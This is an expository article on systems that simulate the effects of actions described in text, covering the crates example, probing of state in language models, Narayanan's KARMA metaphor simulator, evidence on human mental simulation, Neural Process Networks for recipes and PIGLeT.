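# Learned simulators of described actions and how to inspect them

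## What it means to simulate an action described in words

A simulator of described actions is a computer system that reads a description of a situation and of what somebody did in it, then works out the resulting situation. For example, if there are six eggs and a cook breaks two, the result should be four whole eggs. Programmers have written such systems by hand since the 1970s. More recent ones are neural networks, which learn the effects of actions from many examples. Researchers often call them world models, which the survey *World Models* (2026) defines as internal predictive models of how an environment evolves and how that evolution depends on an agent's actions.

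Anyone can open the code of a hand-written simulator and find the line that governs breaking an egg. A trained network has a very large number of learned weights instead of such lines, and much of the research in this area is about whether people can still find out what it computes.

### Two crates, some apples and an orange

The simplest simulators deal with a described world, which is a situation given in words whose objects change as the text reports actions. *Language (Re)modelling* (Tamari, Shani and colleagues, 2020), a position paper on language understanding, gives a small example. Two crates contain four boxes each. A box can hold up to five objects, and people can move objects between boxes or take them out of boxes and crates. At the start, the first box of the first crate holds two apples, and the second box of the second crate holds one orange and one apple. Somebody moves the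 two apples into the first box of the second crate. Then somebody removes all apples from the second crate.

One orange remains. A reader gets there in a few seconds, and a program needs only three rules:

- An object is in a container if it lies directly in it, or if it lies in something that is itself in that container.
- To move a kind of object from one box to another, take every object of that kind out of the first box and put it in the second, provided the second then holds no more than five.
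- To remove a kind of object from a container, delete every object of that kind that is in the container.

| | Crate 1, box 1 | Crate 2, box 1 | Crate 2, box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 apples | nothing | 1 orange, 1 apple |
| After the move | nothing | 2 apples | 1 orange, 1 apple |
| After the removal | nothing | nothing | 1 orange |

The last step depends on the first rule because the fruit is in boxes, but the instruction names a crate. With the rule, a program can go from apple to box to crate, and it finds three apples, two that arrived in the move and one that was there from the start. A program that looked only for apples directly in the second crate would find none and delete nothing. The number three doesn't appear in the story. The story also doesn't state that the other five boxes are empty, so the programmer has to decide that a box without a description holds nothing.

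A program can get the ending right without simulating every step. The last instruction removes all the apples, so a program that skipped the move would still output one orange for the second crate. Asking how many apples somebody took out is a better test, because only a program that had accounted for the move would output three.

Tamari and colleagues tested two question-answering systems of the time on the story and found that they answered questions about the initial state notably better than questions about the final one. Systems that mostly match questions to text would be expected to do this, because the story describes the initial state explicitly but not the final one. The researchers concluded that the systems lacked a way to simulate the effects of actions, including common-sense effects, such as a container's contents moving with it. Their diagnosis is useful, although a sanity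 check on one story, without published scores, is weak evidence for it.

### States, actions and the rule that connects them

A state is everything about the world at one moment that matters for what can happen next. Each row of the table is a state. The colour of the crates is not part of it, because no action in this world depends on colour. An action is a change that somebody makes, such as the move or the removal. The transition function, T, takes a state and an action and returns the next state:

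T(s, a) = s′

If S is the set of possible states and A the set of possible actions, T is a function from S × A to S. A story with several actions applies T once per action, each time to the previous result, so the crates story is T(T(s₀, move), remove). State tracking means keeping the state correct through such a series. An error in one step carries over into the next, so an early error in a rollout, a run of many simulated steps, can affect many later predictions.

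The parser first turns a sentence into an action. For the sentence about transferring apples, it might produce move(apple, crate 1 box 1, crate 2 box 1). The executor then applies T to the result. Either part can be good while the other is bad, so a system might identify the right action but compute the wrong consequence. The two parts aren't completely separate, though. "The apples" in the story means the two apples in that particular box, and a parser can determine this only by consulting the current state. Tamari and colleagues similarly say that nobody fully understands the instruction to remove all apples from the second crate without a fairly accurate picture of what the crate contains.

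Some sentences in the story report no action. The sentence saying that a box can hold up to five objects changes T, not the contents of any box. In a companion paper, *Ecological Semantics*, Tamari, Shahaf and colleagues (2020) built this distinction into a hand-written executor using Inform 7, a programming language for text adventures that reads rather like English. In one example, a shopper at a fruit market has a bag that can hold up to 20 kilograms before bursting. The sentence about the limit becomes a rule, the shopping becomes a series of actions, and running the program shows whether the bag bursts. A neural model of the day, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, rated bursting as very likely whether the number in the text was three, two, one or none.

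A symbolic executor, written by a programmer as explicit rules, can be both correct and easy to read, but it covers only what the programmer thought of. Tamari and colleagues give the example of Alchemy, a dataset of instructions for pouring, mixing and draining beakers of coloured liquid. A person can easily see that beakers are like boxes, but the crates program can't carry out a single Alchemy instruction until someone adds rules for pouring and mixing.

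### Napoleon, some hackers and a senator

Figurative language makes that weakness much worse. The second example in *Language (Re)modelling* is a sentence in which Napoleon, "the head of the French Army", attacks a Russian fort. An army has no literal head. A metaphor describes one field, the target domain, in terms from a familiar field, the source domain. Here the target is a military organisation and the source is the human body. Readers can use what they know about bodies to infer something the sentence leaves out. Heads and bodies move together, so if Napoleon advanced on the fort, his army probably did too.

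Tamari and colleagues tried the sentence on another model, which predicts whether one statement follows from another. It rated the sentence as very likely to contradict the statement that the French Army moved towards the fort but did not enter it. That statement may not follow from the sentence, but the two are surely compatible.

Suppose a programmer writes a rule for "attack". For an army, the rule might be that the attackers move to the target's position and apply force, and that the defenders lose men or ground. The paper's next example is "Russian hackers attacked the Pentagon networks". Here nobody moves, and the state has to contain accounts and data instead of troops and positions. In "The senator attacked the media", the attack consists only of words, and it changes somebody's reputation or the public mood. These three uses of "attack" need different states as well as different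 rules.

Tamari and colleagues argue that writing three rules and having the parser choose among them, like senses in a dictionary, would miss some of the ways such verbs depend on context. They mention elections that "seem like a circus". Listeners immediately match the candidates to the clowns and don't look for the elephants, but no dictionary lists which parts of a circus carry over to an election.

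I would be wrong to treat this as a proof that rules cannot handle metaphor.

The argument against hand-built simulators concerns the effort they take to build and how much language they cover. Srini Narayanan's KARMA, a hand-built simulator from the 1990s, could interpret metaphors, but Tamari and colleagues object that nobody managed to scale up early programs of this kind.

### The proposal of 2020

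Their own suggestion was to let a neural network learn the executor. The network would represent internal states and actions as numbers rather than symbols such as "crate 2", and it would learn the transition function, so a programmer wouldn't have to write it. They took the idea from embodied cognitive linguistics, which holds that people understand language by mentally re-enacting what it describes, and that they understand abstract ideas through bodily experience of force, motion and containment. A network that had learned about force and motion in general might then handle the examples of the army, the hackers and the senator.

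The paper sets out a roadmap in three stages. In the first, programmers still write the executor and a library of background knowledge (that boxes are containers, for instance), and only the parser learns. This stage aims to handle literal language about unfamiliar situations, so that the same system could deal with crates and then beakers. In the second, the parser and the executor are both neural, and the library stays hand-written. According to the paper, training a learned executor would probably require a hand-written one. In the third, the system also learns the library, still as program code. Work on this stage could go on alongside the other two. The paper leaves aside the case in which a network learns everything at once.

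That proposal sketched an architecture but had no working system, and the field developed differently. Large language models come close to the case it had set aside, since they learn mostly from text and have no separate parser, executor or library. In his doctoral thesis, *What's my model inside of?*, Tamari (2023) conceded that few researchers, himself included, had expected so much reasoning and world knowledge to come from text alone. He maintained that the framework had been right to predict trouble with changing states, and noted that ChatGPT still failed on an old set of very simple synthetic stories. That trouble has since disappeared for short literal stories. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) found that models of about 70 billion parameters made almost no errors in following objects from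 place to place.

The diagram of the 2020 design showed the executor as a separate box, so researchers would have known where to look for it. But if anything in a language model does an executor's job, researchers have to find it.

### What there is to look at inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers it uses to compute these probabilities, so that it assigns higher probabilities to the words that actually come next. Fine-tuning trains the finished model further on a smaller, more specialised body of text.

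Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. The text enters as one list of numbers per word. Each layer computes a new list for every word, drawing on the lists for other words, so after a few layers the numbers at the word "beaker" can depend on information about that beaker elsewhere in the text. These lists, called activations, differ from text to text, whereas the weights stay the same after training. Any record the model keeps that a particular beaker is now empty must therefore be in the activations, and anything like a transition function must be in the weights.

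Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, looked for this record in two language models, BART and T5. They fine-tuned the models on Alchemy to predict the next instruction from the initial contents of the beakers and the instructions so far. The training text never stated what the beakers held after each step. They then froze the weights and trained a probe.

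A probe, or probing classifier, is a second, usually small model that learns to predict some property from the activations of the first (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). To find out whether the first beaker is empty, Li, Nye and Andreas averaged the activations at the words that introduce that beaker, which gave one list of numbers, h. They used the language model to turn each candidate answer ("the first beaker has 1 red", and so on) into another list, e. Each candidate's score is e · Wh, where W is a table of numbers that the probe learns from examples with known contents. The candidate with the highest score is the readout. The researchers deliberately kept the probe this simple, expecting that it could read off what the language model had already worked out but could not work out the contents by itself.

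The probe gave the right contents for about 75% of beakers, compared with 62.7% for assuming that no beaker ever changes. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, found that its successes came almost entirely from easy cases. There are seven beakers and an instruction affects at most two, so most beakers at any moment are as they were at the start. Many of the others are empty, which can be inferred from the word "drain". The probe scored 86.8% on these easy cases, which made up 87.6% of the total, and 3.1% on the rest. As in the orange example, a system can get the final state right without having tracked the changes that led to it. Kim and Schuster left open whether the fault lay with the models or with the test.

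A probe can also mislead by memorising its training labels. One check that Belinkov reviews is to train the same probe on random labels. If it does well on those too, its accuracy reveals little about the model. A more basic problem is that even a probe that passes this check shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it. *Baked-in State Probing* (2022), for example, compared probes with the models' own predictions, which suggested that the models were either not capturing the state or not using it.

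Researchers test whether a model uses the information by intervening, which means changing the activations and watching the output. Li, Nye and Andreas wrote two texts about the same seven beakers, one in which somebody drains the first beaker and one in which somebody drains the second. They ran the model on both, then replaced the first text's activations for the second beaker with those from the second text. The patched activations match no text the model had received. If they stand for a world in which both beakers are empty, the model should avoid instructions that pour from, mix or drain either one.

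With T5, 75.4% of the instructions after the swap made sense with both beakers empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% from the two unaltered texts. For BART the figure was 57.7%, against 20.4% and 16.1%. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls this "tentative evidence" of an approximate representation of the state, which seems about right. The swap involved only draining, so a representation that merely marked a beaker as emptied would produce the same result. The experiment could not show whether the models also represented specific contents, such as two units of green and one of red.

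### Reading the state, setting the state, reading the rule

Inspecting a learned simulator can mean any of three things. The first is reading its state from the activations, for example finding that the second crate now holds three apples and an orange. The usual measure is decodability, the accuracy with which a probe can do this. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives a more exact criterion. Let w be the real situation, z the activations that a description of w produces, and φ(w) the feature of interest, such as the number of apples in the second crate. The network contains a model of that feature if some simple function g gives g(z) ≈ φ(w). The paper adds that no equally simple function should get the same answer directly from the text, since the network then need not have worked anything out. Decoding that a beaker has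 been drained is doubtful evidence by this standard, because a simple function may be able to get that from the text.

The second, editability, is the ability to set the state by changing the activations to represent a different situation, and to get predictions that fit it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg illustrate this with a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron tracked the reviewer's mood. The network wrote unfavourable text when researchers fixed the neuron at zero and favourable text when they fixed it at one. The neuron determined only the tone, not which character came next, so editing one part of a state can give real but quite limited control.

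The third is to find the rule the system uses to get from one state to the next. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg leave the effects of actions to future work, and being able to read the state does not reveal them. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Melanie Mitchell describes a scale of models, from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, that illustrates the difference. At the bottom is a table of memorised answers. Next is a map of the solar system, from which one can tell which planet is closest to the Sun. With an orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, one can also predict where the planets will be tomorrow. Only with a simulator that includes gravity can one work out what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were five percent heavier.

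The crate example includes a case like that of the heavier Sun. No box in the story ever holds more than two objects, so the limit of five never applies. An executor with the limit passes through the same states as one without it, and even a perfect probe would give the same readings for both. Someone who could set the state could put five apples in a box, have the system add a sixth, and see what happened, but this would test the limit only for that box and that number. In the hand-written program, the limit can be read directly from the code, and it applies to every box.

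## KARMA, a hand-built simulator that interprets metaphors

KARMA is a hand-written program like the one for the crates, but it handles much harder text, such as newspaper stories that describe governments as stumbling and economies as falling ill. Srini Narayanan built it for his 1997 doctoral thesis at Berkeley. The name stands for Knowledge-based Action Representations for Metaphor and Aspect. One part simulates bodily actions such as walking, another models economic policy, and a set of maps connects the two. Given a headline about a government stumbling, the program simulates a person walking and stumbling, then uses the maps to work out what this means for the government's plans.

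### Walking as circles, boxes and tokens

Narayanan wrote each bodily action as an action schema, which he called an X-schema. An X-schema is a type of Petri net, a diagram that computer scientists use to describe systems in which several things can happen at once. *Processing Natural Language About Ongoing Actions* (Doubleday, Trott and Feldman, 2016) explains the basic mechanism. A Petri net has places, usually drawn as circles, and transitions, drawn as boxes, with arrows between them. Places hold tokens, which are counters. A place might stand for a condition, such as slippery ground, or a supply of something, such as energy. A transition is an event, such as taking a step. It fires when the places that lead into it hold the right tokens, using up tokens from some of those places and adding tokens to the places it leads to. The number of tokens in each place is called the marking, and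 it is the complete state of the net.

In an X-schema, the places that lead into a transition are of different types, which Narayanan (1997), in *Talking the Talk is Like Walking the Walk*, defines as follows:

- An enable place must hold a token, and the token stays there when the transition fires.
- An inhibitory place must be empty.
- A resource place must hold at least as many tokens as the number on its arrow, and firing removes that many.

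When the transition fires, the number of tokens M(p) in each resource place p becomes M(p) − w, where w is the number on the arrow from p to the transition. Each place that an arrow from the transition leads to gains the number of tokens on that arrow.

A very simplified model of walking has a single transition, for taking a step. The walker must be upright (an enable place), the ground must not be slippery (an inhibitory place), and each step uses one unit of energy (a resource place).

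| | Upright | Slippery | Energy | Steps taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| After one step | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| After two steps | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| The walker reaches ice | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the last row, a token has arrived in the "slippery" place from outside because the walker noticed the ice. The transition can no longer fire, even though the walker has enough energy for another step. Each row is a state, as in the crates example, and the firing rule serves as the transition function. The story about the crates had to supply every action, but a Petri net continues by itself as long as some transition can fire, so a single verb can start a whole rollout.

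Narayanan's own walking schema has more parts. The walker gets ready, tests the footing and takes a step, and repeats this at a set rate until a perceptual process detects that the walker has reached the destination. If the footing test fails, the cycle stops. Settings such as the rate can also distinguish related verbs. Doubleday and colleagues point out that "crawl", "amble", "walk", "run" and "dash" form a scale of increasing speed, so such verbs can share a schema.

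"Jack is walking to the store" and "Jack has walked to the store" differ in what linguists call aspect, the way grammar directs attention to one stage of an event. The walking schema doesn't deal with aspect, so Narayanan handled it with a second net, the controller, which is the same for all actions. It has nodes for stages such as being ready, under way, suspended and finished. The grammar of the sentence determines where the first tokens go. "Is walking" activates the ongoing stage, so the program can infer that Jack has set out, has not arrived and is using energy. "Has walked" activates the result stage, so Jack is at the store and may be tired.

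Narayanan's program also deals with an old puzzle, the imperfective paradox. "Jack was walking" implies that Jack walked, but "Jack was walking to the store" doesn't imply that he walked to the store, because he might have turned back. Theories that define meaning by truth conditions had to add special machinery to explain this difference. In the program, plain walking produces a result after every two steps, whereas walking to the store produces one only when the walker gets there.

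### From a stumble to a failed plan

Narayanan didn't write a step-by-step simulation of economic policy. For that side he used a Bayesian network, which is a set of variables connected by arrows. Each variable has a table with the probability of each of its values, given the values of the variables that point to it. The probability of a complete situation is the product of one entry from each table:

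P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

A variable's parents are the variables that point to it. If somebody fixes the value of one variable, standard calculations update the probabilities of the others. For instance, learning that a government has suspended a plan might raise the probability that the plan will fail.

The maps link objects, attributes and events in one domain to those in the other. The map ACTOR IS MOVER identifies whoever carries out a policy with whoever is walking. Another map turns taking a step into implementing a policy. The program also covers health metaphors, and one map for these links an incompetent doctor to a government.

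The thesis works through one example in full, the headline "Indian Government Stumbling in Implementing Liberalization Plan". *Srinivas Sankara Narayanan* (2011), a critical blog post by someone who read all 300 pages of the thesis, reproduces the input and output. Narayanan translated the headline by hand into the six entries that KARMA took as input: the context is economic policy, the type of policy is liberalization, the actor is the Indian government, the event is a stumble, the aspect is progressive (the "-ing" form), and the sentence is a description.

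From these entries, the program ran a simulation of walking and applied the maps to the result. The output repeats most of the input and adds several inferences. The plan's status is first "ongoing" and then "suspend", and the outcome is "fail", with the number 0.6. Free trade and deregulation also appear, although neither is in the headline, presumably because they are parts of liberalization in the model of economic policy.

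Each of these entries has two numbers. The blogger could not work out what the first one meant, but it looks like a time step, and the second looks like a probability. On that reading, the plan is certainly under way at time 0 and certainly suspended at time 1, when it has a 60% chance of failing. The stumble probably leads to failure because it interrupts a walk, and a walker who does not recover will fall. In economic policy, the interruption corresponds to a suspended plan and the fall to a failed one. The 0.6 comes from a hand-made and very simplified model, so it reflects what a stumble ordinarily suggests about a plan and is not a forecast for Indian economic reform.

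A dictionary entry defining "stumble" as "get into difficulties" would be enough to conclude that the plan was in trouble. The simulation adds that the government had already begun, that it has stopped for now, and that it could still recover. It also gives different results for "is stumbling" and "has stumbled" without a separate entry for each. This is the main advantage of running the action over looking up the word, although someone had to write the walking schema first.

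### How much it covered, and how Narayanan tested it

According to the blog post, Narayanan developed the program on 20 sentences, about 750 words in all, and tested it on nine snippets totalling 116 words. He designed the model of economic policy, the schemas and the maps to handle those 20 sentences, which is a lot of manual work for a page or two of text.

The blogger's objections to the test matter more than its size. The test snippets seemed chosen to resemble the development sentences in vocabulary and theme. Narayanan coded each one by hand and simplified awkward phrases, in one case by dropping the words "perception of". He also added facts that the program needed but lacked, such as that the North American trade agreement NAFTA affects Mexico. He then judged for himself whether the output matched his intuitions, which it mostly did. The blogger compared the exercise to the Georgetown–IBM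 experiment, a famous 1950s demonstration of machine translation.

Most of this rests on one reader's account, but Narayanan's own publications support the point about input. *Moving Right Along* (Narayanan, 1999), a later paper on the same model, reports that the program received "a preparsed version" of stories taken from newspaper articles and could generate common-sense inferences consistent with them. That is a reasonable claim about what the program can do, but neither it nor a test in which Narayanan supplies missing facts can establish how often the program would be right about a story he had never seen.

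Narayanan also told the program that every snippet was about economic policy, so it never had to decide whether a word such as "stumble" was literal. Checking whether a sentence makes sense literally would not always settle that question. Bergen, in *Mental simulation in literal and figurative language understanding*, gives the example of a teacher who reports that the students were "glued to their seats", which could be figurative or could describe actual glue. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" makes no literal sense, but it has no obvious figurative meaning either.

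### What a person can read and change in it

KARMA's state and rules are in plain view, whereas researchers later had to search for their equivalents inside neural networks. A user can read the state of the walk from the marking, without training a probe that might merely memorise its labels. The arrows and the numbers on them show the rule. A user who thinks a stumble should carry a lower risk of failure can change the relevant table in the Bayesian network.

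Setting the state is just as direct. Doubleday and colleagues later used the same schemas, under the name X-nets, to control a simulated robot with typed or spoken commands. While the robot is on its way to a blue box, the user can say "Robot1, stop moving!" The system then puts a token in a place called Suspend. If the action is under way, a transition fires and the robot stops. A command to continue puts a token in the Resume place, which restarts the robot if it has been suspended and otherwise has no effect. If the user tells the robot to dash to the green box instead, the system marks both Suspend and Restart and supplies a new destination and a higher speed. Each command is an intervention in a running simulator, and its effect follows from the diagram. The system can also check the marking at any time to determine whether an action is about to begin, is in progress or has just finished.

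Petri nets also allow a property to be checked across all reachable states. Narayanan states a theorem that every X-schema is equivalent to a bounded Petri net of a well-studied kind. In a bounded net, no place can ever hold more than some fixed number of tokens, so there are only finitely many markings. A program can therefore, in principle, list every marking that can be reached from a given start and check whether the walker ever steps on ice. Trying out one crate and one number of apples could not give that kind of assurance. The list can get extremely long, though, when a net has many places.

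Being able to inspect the rules does not make them correct. A critic can read the mapping from incompetent doctors to governments and still think it is a bad one. Inspection also covers only what the program does. The person who turned the headline into six entries decided that "stumbling" was an event, that the government was doing it, and that the topic was economic policy. Much of the interpretation happened in that step, which has no code to inspect.

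### Why it did not grow

To interpret a headline about an overheating economy, KARMA would need a schema for heat, new maps from temperature to economic activity, and perhaps new variables in the Bayesian network. For a story about a stumbling football club, it would need a new target model. Somebody has to write each of these by hand and make sure it works with the existing parts. Tamari and colleagues had this labour in mind when they proposed that a network should learn the executor.

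How fast the work grows depends on how general the maps are. If every pair of domains needs its own maps, ten source domains and ten target domains could need up to a hundred sets. If a few general maps such as ACTOR IS MOVER cover most cases, the number is much smaller, and adding a new target domain mostly means describing that domain. Conceptual metaphor theory, the tradition in linguistics behind KARMA, favours general maps because it holds that people understand many abstract subjects through a limited set of bodily experiences. But the blogger found that the actual maps were often very specific and tailored to particular sentences, which suggests that the general maps weren't enough, even within economic policy.

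### Do people simulate what they read?

Narayanan used a model of motor control to represent actions such as stumbling in KARMA, partly because he thought the brain might contain similar controllers for real movement and might also be able to use them to interpret language. This idea became part of a theory called simulation semantics. In Bergen's version, the listener first gets instructions for a simulation from the sentence, then runs it using brain systems for perception and movement, and draws inferences from the result.

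The theory has roots in engineering as well as psychology. Bergen describes how a machine that carries out spoken commands already needs structures to control its movements, and can use the same structures to understand a sentence when it isn't moving. This is a good argument for designing a robot that way, but it doesn't prove that people work like this.

The best-known evidence from reaction times that understanding a sentence involves the motor system is the action-sentence compatibility effect, which Glenberg and Kaschak reported in 2002. Participants read a sentence such as "Andy gave you the pizza" and responded by pressing a button. Some had to move their hand towards their body to reach it, and others had to move it away. According to Bergen's summary, people were slower to respond to "Andy gave you the pizza" when they had to move their hand away, and slower to respond to "You gave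 the pizza to Andy" when they had to move it towards themselves. If people could understand the sentences without involving the motor system, the direction of the movement should have made no difference.

In one vision experiment, people who had read that a man hammered a nail into the floor recognised a picture of a nail pointing down faster than one of a horizontal nail. In another, people who had heard "The ant climbed" took longer to tell a circle from a square in the upper part of their visual field. Supporters of the theory count both results as evidence for it, although a match between sentence and picture made people faster in the first experiment and slower in the second. There may be good reasons for the difference, but a theory compatible with either effect is harder to test unless it predicts which one will occur.

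Brain imaging bears more directly on metaphor. *The Neural Career of Sensory-motor Metaphors* (Desai, Binder and colleagues, 2011) compared literal sentences such as "The daughter grasped the flowers" with metaphorical ones such as "The public grasped the idea" and abstract ones such as "The public understood the idea". The literal and metaphorical sentences both activated a region on the left side of the brain involved in planning actions. This is roughly what one would expect if people process metaphors in something like the way KARMA does. It doesn't establish that people need this activity to understand the sentence, since the activity could be a by-product of reading a verb with a physical meaning.

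The reaction-time evidence has held up less well. Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2022), who included both original discoverers of the action-sentence compatibility effect, organised a replication in 18 laboratories. None of the laboratories found a reliable effect, and the combined estimate was essentially zero. Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026) note in *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?* that some early effects in the wider literature depended strongly on the task or context, and that others failed to replicate. They cite a 2013 study which found that people can understand descriptions of motion without activating the brain regions for visual motion.

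Casto and colleagues leave room for simulation in their proposal, first posted in 2025, which distinguishes between shallow and deep understanding. The brain has a core language network, mostly on the left side, that responds to language but not to music or arithmetic. In their view, this network represents meaning only shallowly, based on how people use words. It responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sensible sentence about walking a dog, so plausibility does not seem to affect its response. Severe damage to it can leave a person's knowledge of the world intact. They propose that for deeper understanding, the brain has to export the information to other systems, which build models of minds, objects or places, or recreate what something looks or feels like.

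The best evidence for this export comes from passages that describe what a character believes. A network that specialises in reasoning about minds responds to these passages even when participants only read them. The evidence is thinner for physical reasoning and navigation, and researchers still disagree about when the motor system activates and whether understanding requires it. Casto and colleagues add that activation alone would not prove understanding, because a reader can try to build a mental model from a confusing description and fail.

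On this view, KARMA is at best a model of what people do some of the time. The program simulates walking whenever a text mentions stumbling. A person who has seen many headlines about stumbling governments might get by with a shallow reading, while someone with savings in India might think more carefully, perhaps using a model of ministers and their motives rather than of legs and footing. The quality of KARMA's inferences doesn't depend on whether people simulate walking too. Whether people do so is harder to settle, partly because researchers have not agreed on a behavioural measure of how deeply someone has understood a sentence.

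## Neural Process Networks and other models that learn actions as operations

KARMA could simulate a stumble only because Narayanan had written a schema for walking. Bosselut, Levy and colleagues (2017), in *Simulating Action Dynamics with Neural Process Networks*, instead trained a network to learn the effects of actions in cooking recipes. They were mainly interested in effects the text leaves out. If the instructions are to add blueberries to a muffin mix and bake it for half an hour, a cook can infer that the blueberries are in the oven and getting hot.

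### From a sentence to a changed ingredient

The Neural Process Network stores each ingredient as a vector of 30 numbers and each of 384 cooking verbs as another vector. It processes a recipe one sentence at a time. In one of the paper's examples, the cook stirs in oats, sugar, flour, corn syrup, milk, vanilla and salt, mixes well, drops spoonfuls onto a cookie sheet, bakes them and lets them cool. The instruction to bake names no ingredient, so the network has to infer which ingredients are baked.

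It first turns the sentence into a vector. From this it computes a weight w_v between 0 and 1 for each verb v, which should be close to 1 for "bake" and close to 0 for the rest. The action vector f is the weighted average of the verb vectors:

f = Σ w_v f_v / Σ w_v

The network then gives each ingredient i a weight a_i. It computes a score d_i for how strongly the current sentence points to that ingredient, and combines this with the ingredient's weight from the sentence before:

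a_i(t) = c₁ d_i + c₂ a_i(t − 1) + c₃ · 0

The network computes the three values of c from the sentence, and they add up to 1. A large c₁ selects the ingredients the sentence refers to, a large c₂ keeps the previous selection, and a large c₃ selects nothing. The baking instruction needs a large c₂.

Next, the network averages the vectors of the selected ingredients and applies the action to the average:

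e = Σ a_i e_i / Σ a_i

k = ReLU(f W e + b)

This is the executor. W is a block of 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 learned numbers, b is a list of 30 more, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. You can think of W as 30 square tables of numbers, or matrices. The action vector determines how much of each to use, and the mixture is a single matrix that turns the old ingredient vector into a new one, k. Each verb is therefore an operation on vectors, built from the same 30 matrices.

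Finally, the network updates each ingredient:

e_i(new) = a_i k + (1 − a_i) e_i

With a weight of 1, k replaces the old vector completely, and with a weight of 0 the ingredient stays as it was.

Six classifiers translate k into words, one each for location, cookedness, temperature, composition, shape and cleanliness. Each multiplies k by a matrix of its own and turns the results into probabilities:

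P(value | k) = softmax(U k + u)

The temperature classifier has three options: hot, cold and room temperature. The location classifier has more than 200 options and also uses the sentence vector. After the baking step, the right answers for the cookies would be hot, cooked and in the oven.

The network correctly selected all seven ingredients at the instruction to let them cool, four sentences after the recipe last named them.

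The equations also show some limits of the design. After "mix the flour and water", both ingredients get the same new vector, which is reasonable because they are now one dough. But the beets and carrots also get the same vector after "wash the beets and carrots", even though they are still separate. If a sentence contains two verbs, the network averages them and applies the result once, so for "wash and cut the beets and carrots" it has no step in which the vegetables are washed but still whole.

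### Who decided that baking makes things hot

The network learned from 65,816 recipes, far too many to label by hand, so Bosselut and colleagues had online workers label 384 verbs instead. For each verb, seven workers voted on which of the six properties it changes, and others supplied the end states. For example, "braise" makes food cooked and hot, and "refrigerate" makes it cold and puts it in the refrigerator. The workers found at least one change for 342 of the verbs. A program then searched the recipes for these verbs and for ingredient names, and labelled each step accordingly. Workers annotated individual steps only in the development recipes and the 700 test recipes.

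Most of what the network learned about the effects of cooking therefore came from a dictionary that people had written. The network had to find the verb and the ingredients, and learn an operation that reproduced the dictionary's entry. A comparison with a program that just looked up the verb would have been useful, but the baselines were all neural networks. The table compares the network with two of them. F1, scored out of 100, is high only if a system finds most of the right items and adds few wrong ones.

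| | Selecting ingredients (F1) | Detecting state changes (F1) | Predicting end states (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network without ingredient memory | 45.9 | 41.2 | 52.7% |
| Recurrent Entity Network, with memory but no action vectors | 48.6 | 42.3 | 53.5% |
| Neural Process Network | 55.4 | 44.7 | 55.1% |

The advantage is clearest in selecting ingredients and quite small in predicting their states. In another version, the researchers took the verb vectors from a standard model of word use and kept them fixed. This barely changed the state scores (44.3 and 55.0%), so learning a special vector for each verb did little to improve state prediction.

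Mixtures were the main difficulty. The network found 74.9% of the affected ingredients that were still in their original form, but only 20.5% of those already combined with others. In one pizza recipe, the last step was to top the pizza with jalapeños. The correct answer was eight ingredients, including the crust, the sauce and three cheeses, but the network selected only the jalapeños.

Gupta and Durrett (2019), in *Effective Use of Transformer Networks for Entity Tracking*, tested a simple rule which assumes that once a recipe mentions an ingredient, every later step involves it. The rule scored 74.6 F1, compared with roughly 56 for the Neural Process Network on a slightly different set of recipes. Their transformer, trained on 600 human-annotated recipes, reached 82.5 but relied heavily on the verbs. It was right only 51.1% of the time when an ingredient came back into use as part of a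 mixture.

Bosselut and colleagues also gave the ingredient vectors to a text generator that had to write the next step of a recipe. After a step that baked a flan for 55 minutes, the generator wrote "Refrigerate until ready to use", which is close to the original instruction to chill the flan for at least eight hours. A generator without the vectors suggested serving the flan at room temperature. Adding the vectors raised the BLEU score, a standard measure of overlap with the real next steps, from 2.83 to 3.74. This is a real improvement, but the score is still very low.

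Researchers still use recipes as a test. *A Highly Clean Recipe Dataset with Ingredient States Annotation for State Probing Task* (2025) reports that large language models got better at following Japanese recipes after training on the ingredient states that recipes usually omit.

### Glass cups, plastic cups and a simulated house

Throwing a glass cup breaks it, but throwing a plastic one usually doesn't, and a dictionary with one entry for "throw" can't capture that difference. For *PIGLeT*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) therefore took their examples from THOR, a 3D simulation of a house in which a robot can slice apples, fill mugs and throw vases at laptops. They recorded 280,000 actions that changed something. Each example came with labels because THOR's programmers had already given every object 42 named attributes, such as size, temperature and whether it is broken.

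PIGLeT has a physical model and a language model. In the physical model, an encoder turns an object's attributes into a vector h, and another network turns the action and the names of its targets into a vector h_a. A small network called MLP then computes the new vectors of two objects together:

[h₁′, h₂′] = MLP(h_a, h₁, h₂)

The network changes the objects jointly because the effect on one can depend on the other. For example, turning on a tap fills a cup only if the cup is under the tap. Accuracy fell from 78.5% to 72.0% when the network changed each object separately. After the network changes the objects, a decoder converts each new vector back into attributes.

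None of this training used English sentences. Further training on just 500 examples with English descriptions connected the two parts. From these examples, the language model learned to turn a sentence such as "The robot throws the vase" into a vector that could replace h_a. The system is close to the second stage of the 2020 roadmap, with a neural parser and a neural executor. As Tamari and colleagues had expected, the learned executor needed a hand-written one to learn from.

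In the test, PIGLeT predicted every attribute correctly for 81.1% of objects, compared with 64.2% for T5, a language model about 100 times as large, and 25.5% for copying the initial state unchanged. The gap between PIGLeT and T5 was wider for types of object missing from the 500 English examples, at 80.2% against 59.1%. This comparison favours PIGLeT, though, because T5 trained on the 500 examples but not on the 280,000 recorded actions. A fairer comparison is with a model that used PIGLeT's trained encoder and decoder but left the physical reasoning to the language model. It scored 53.9%, which is better evidence that a separate executor helped.

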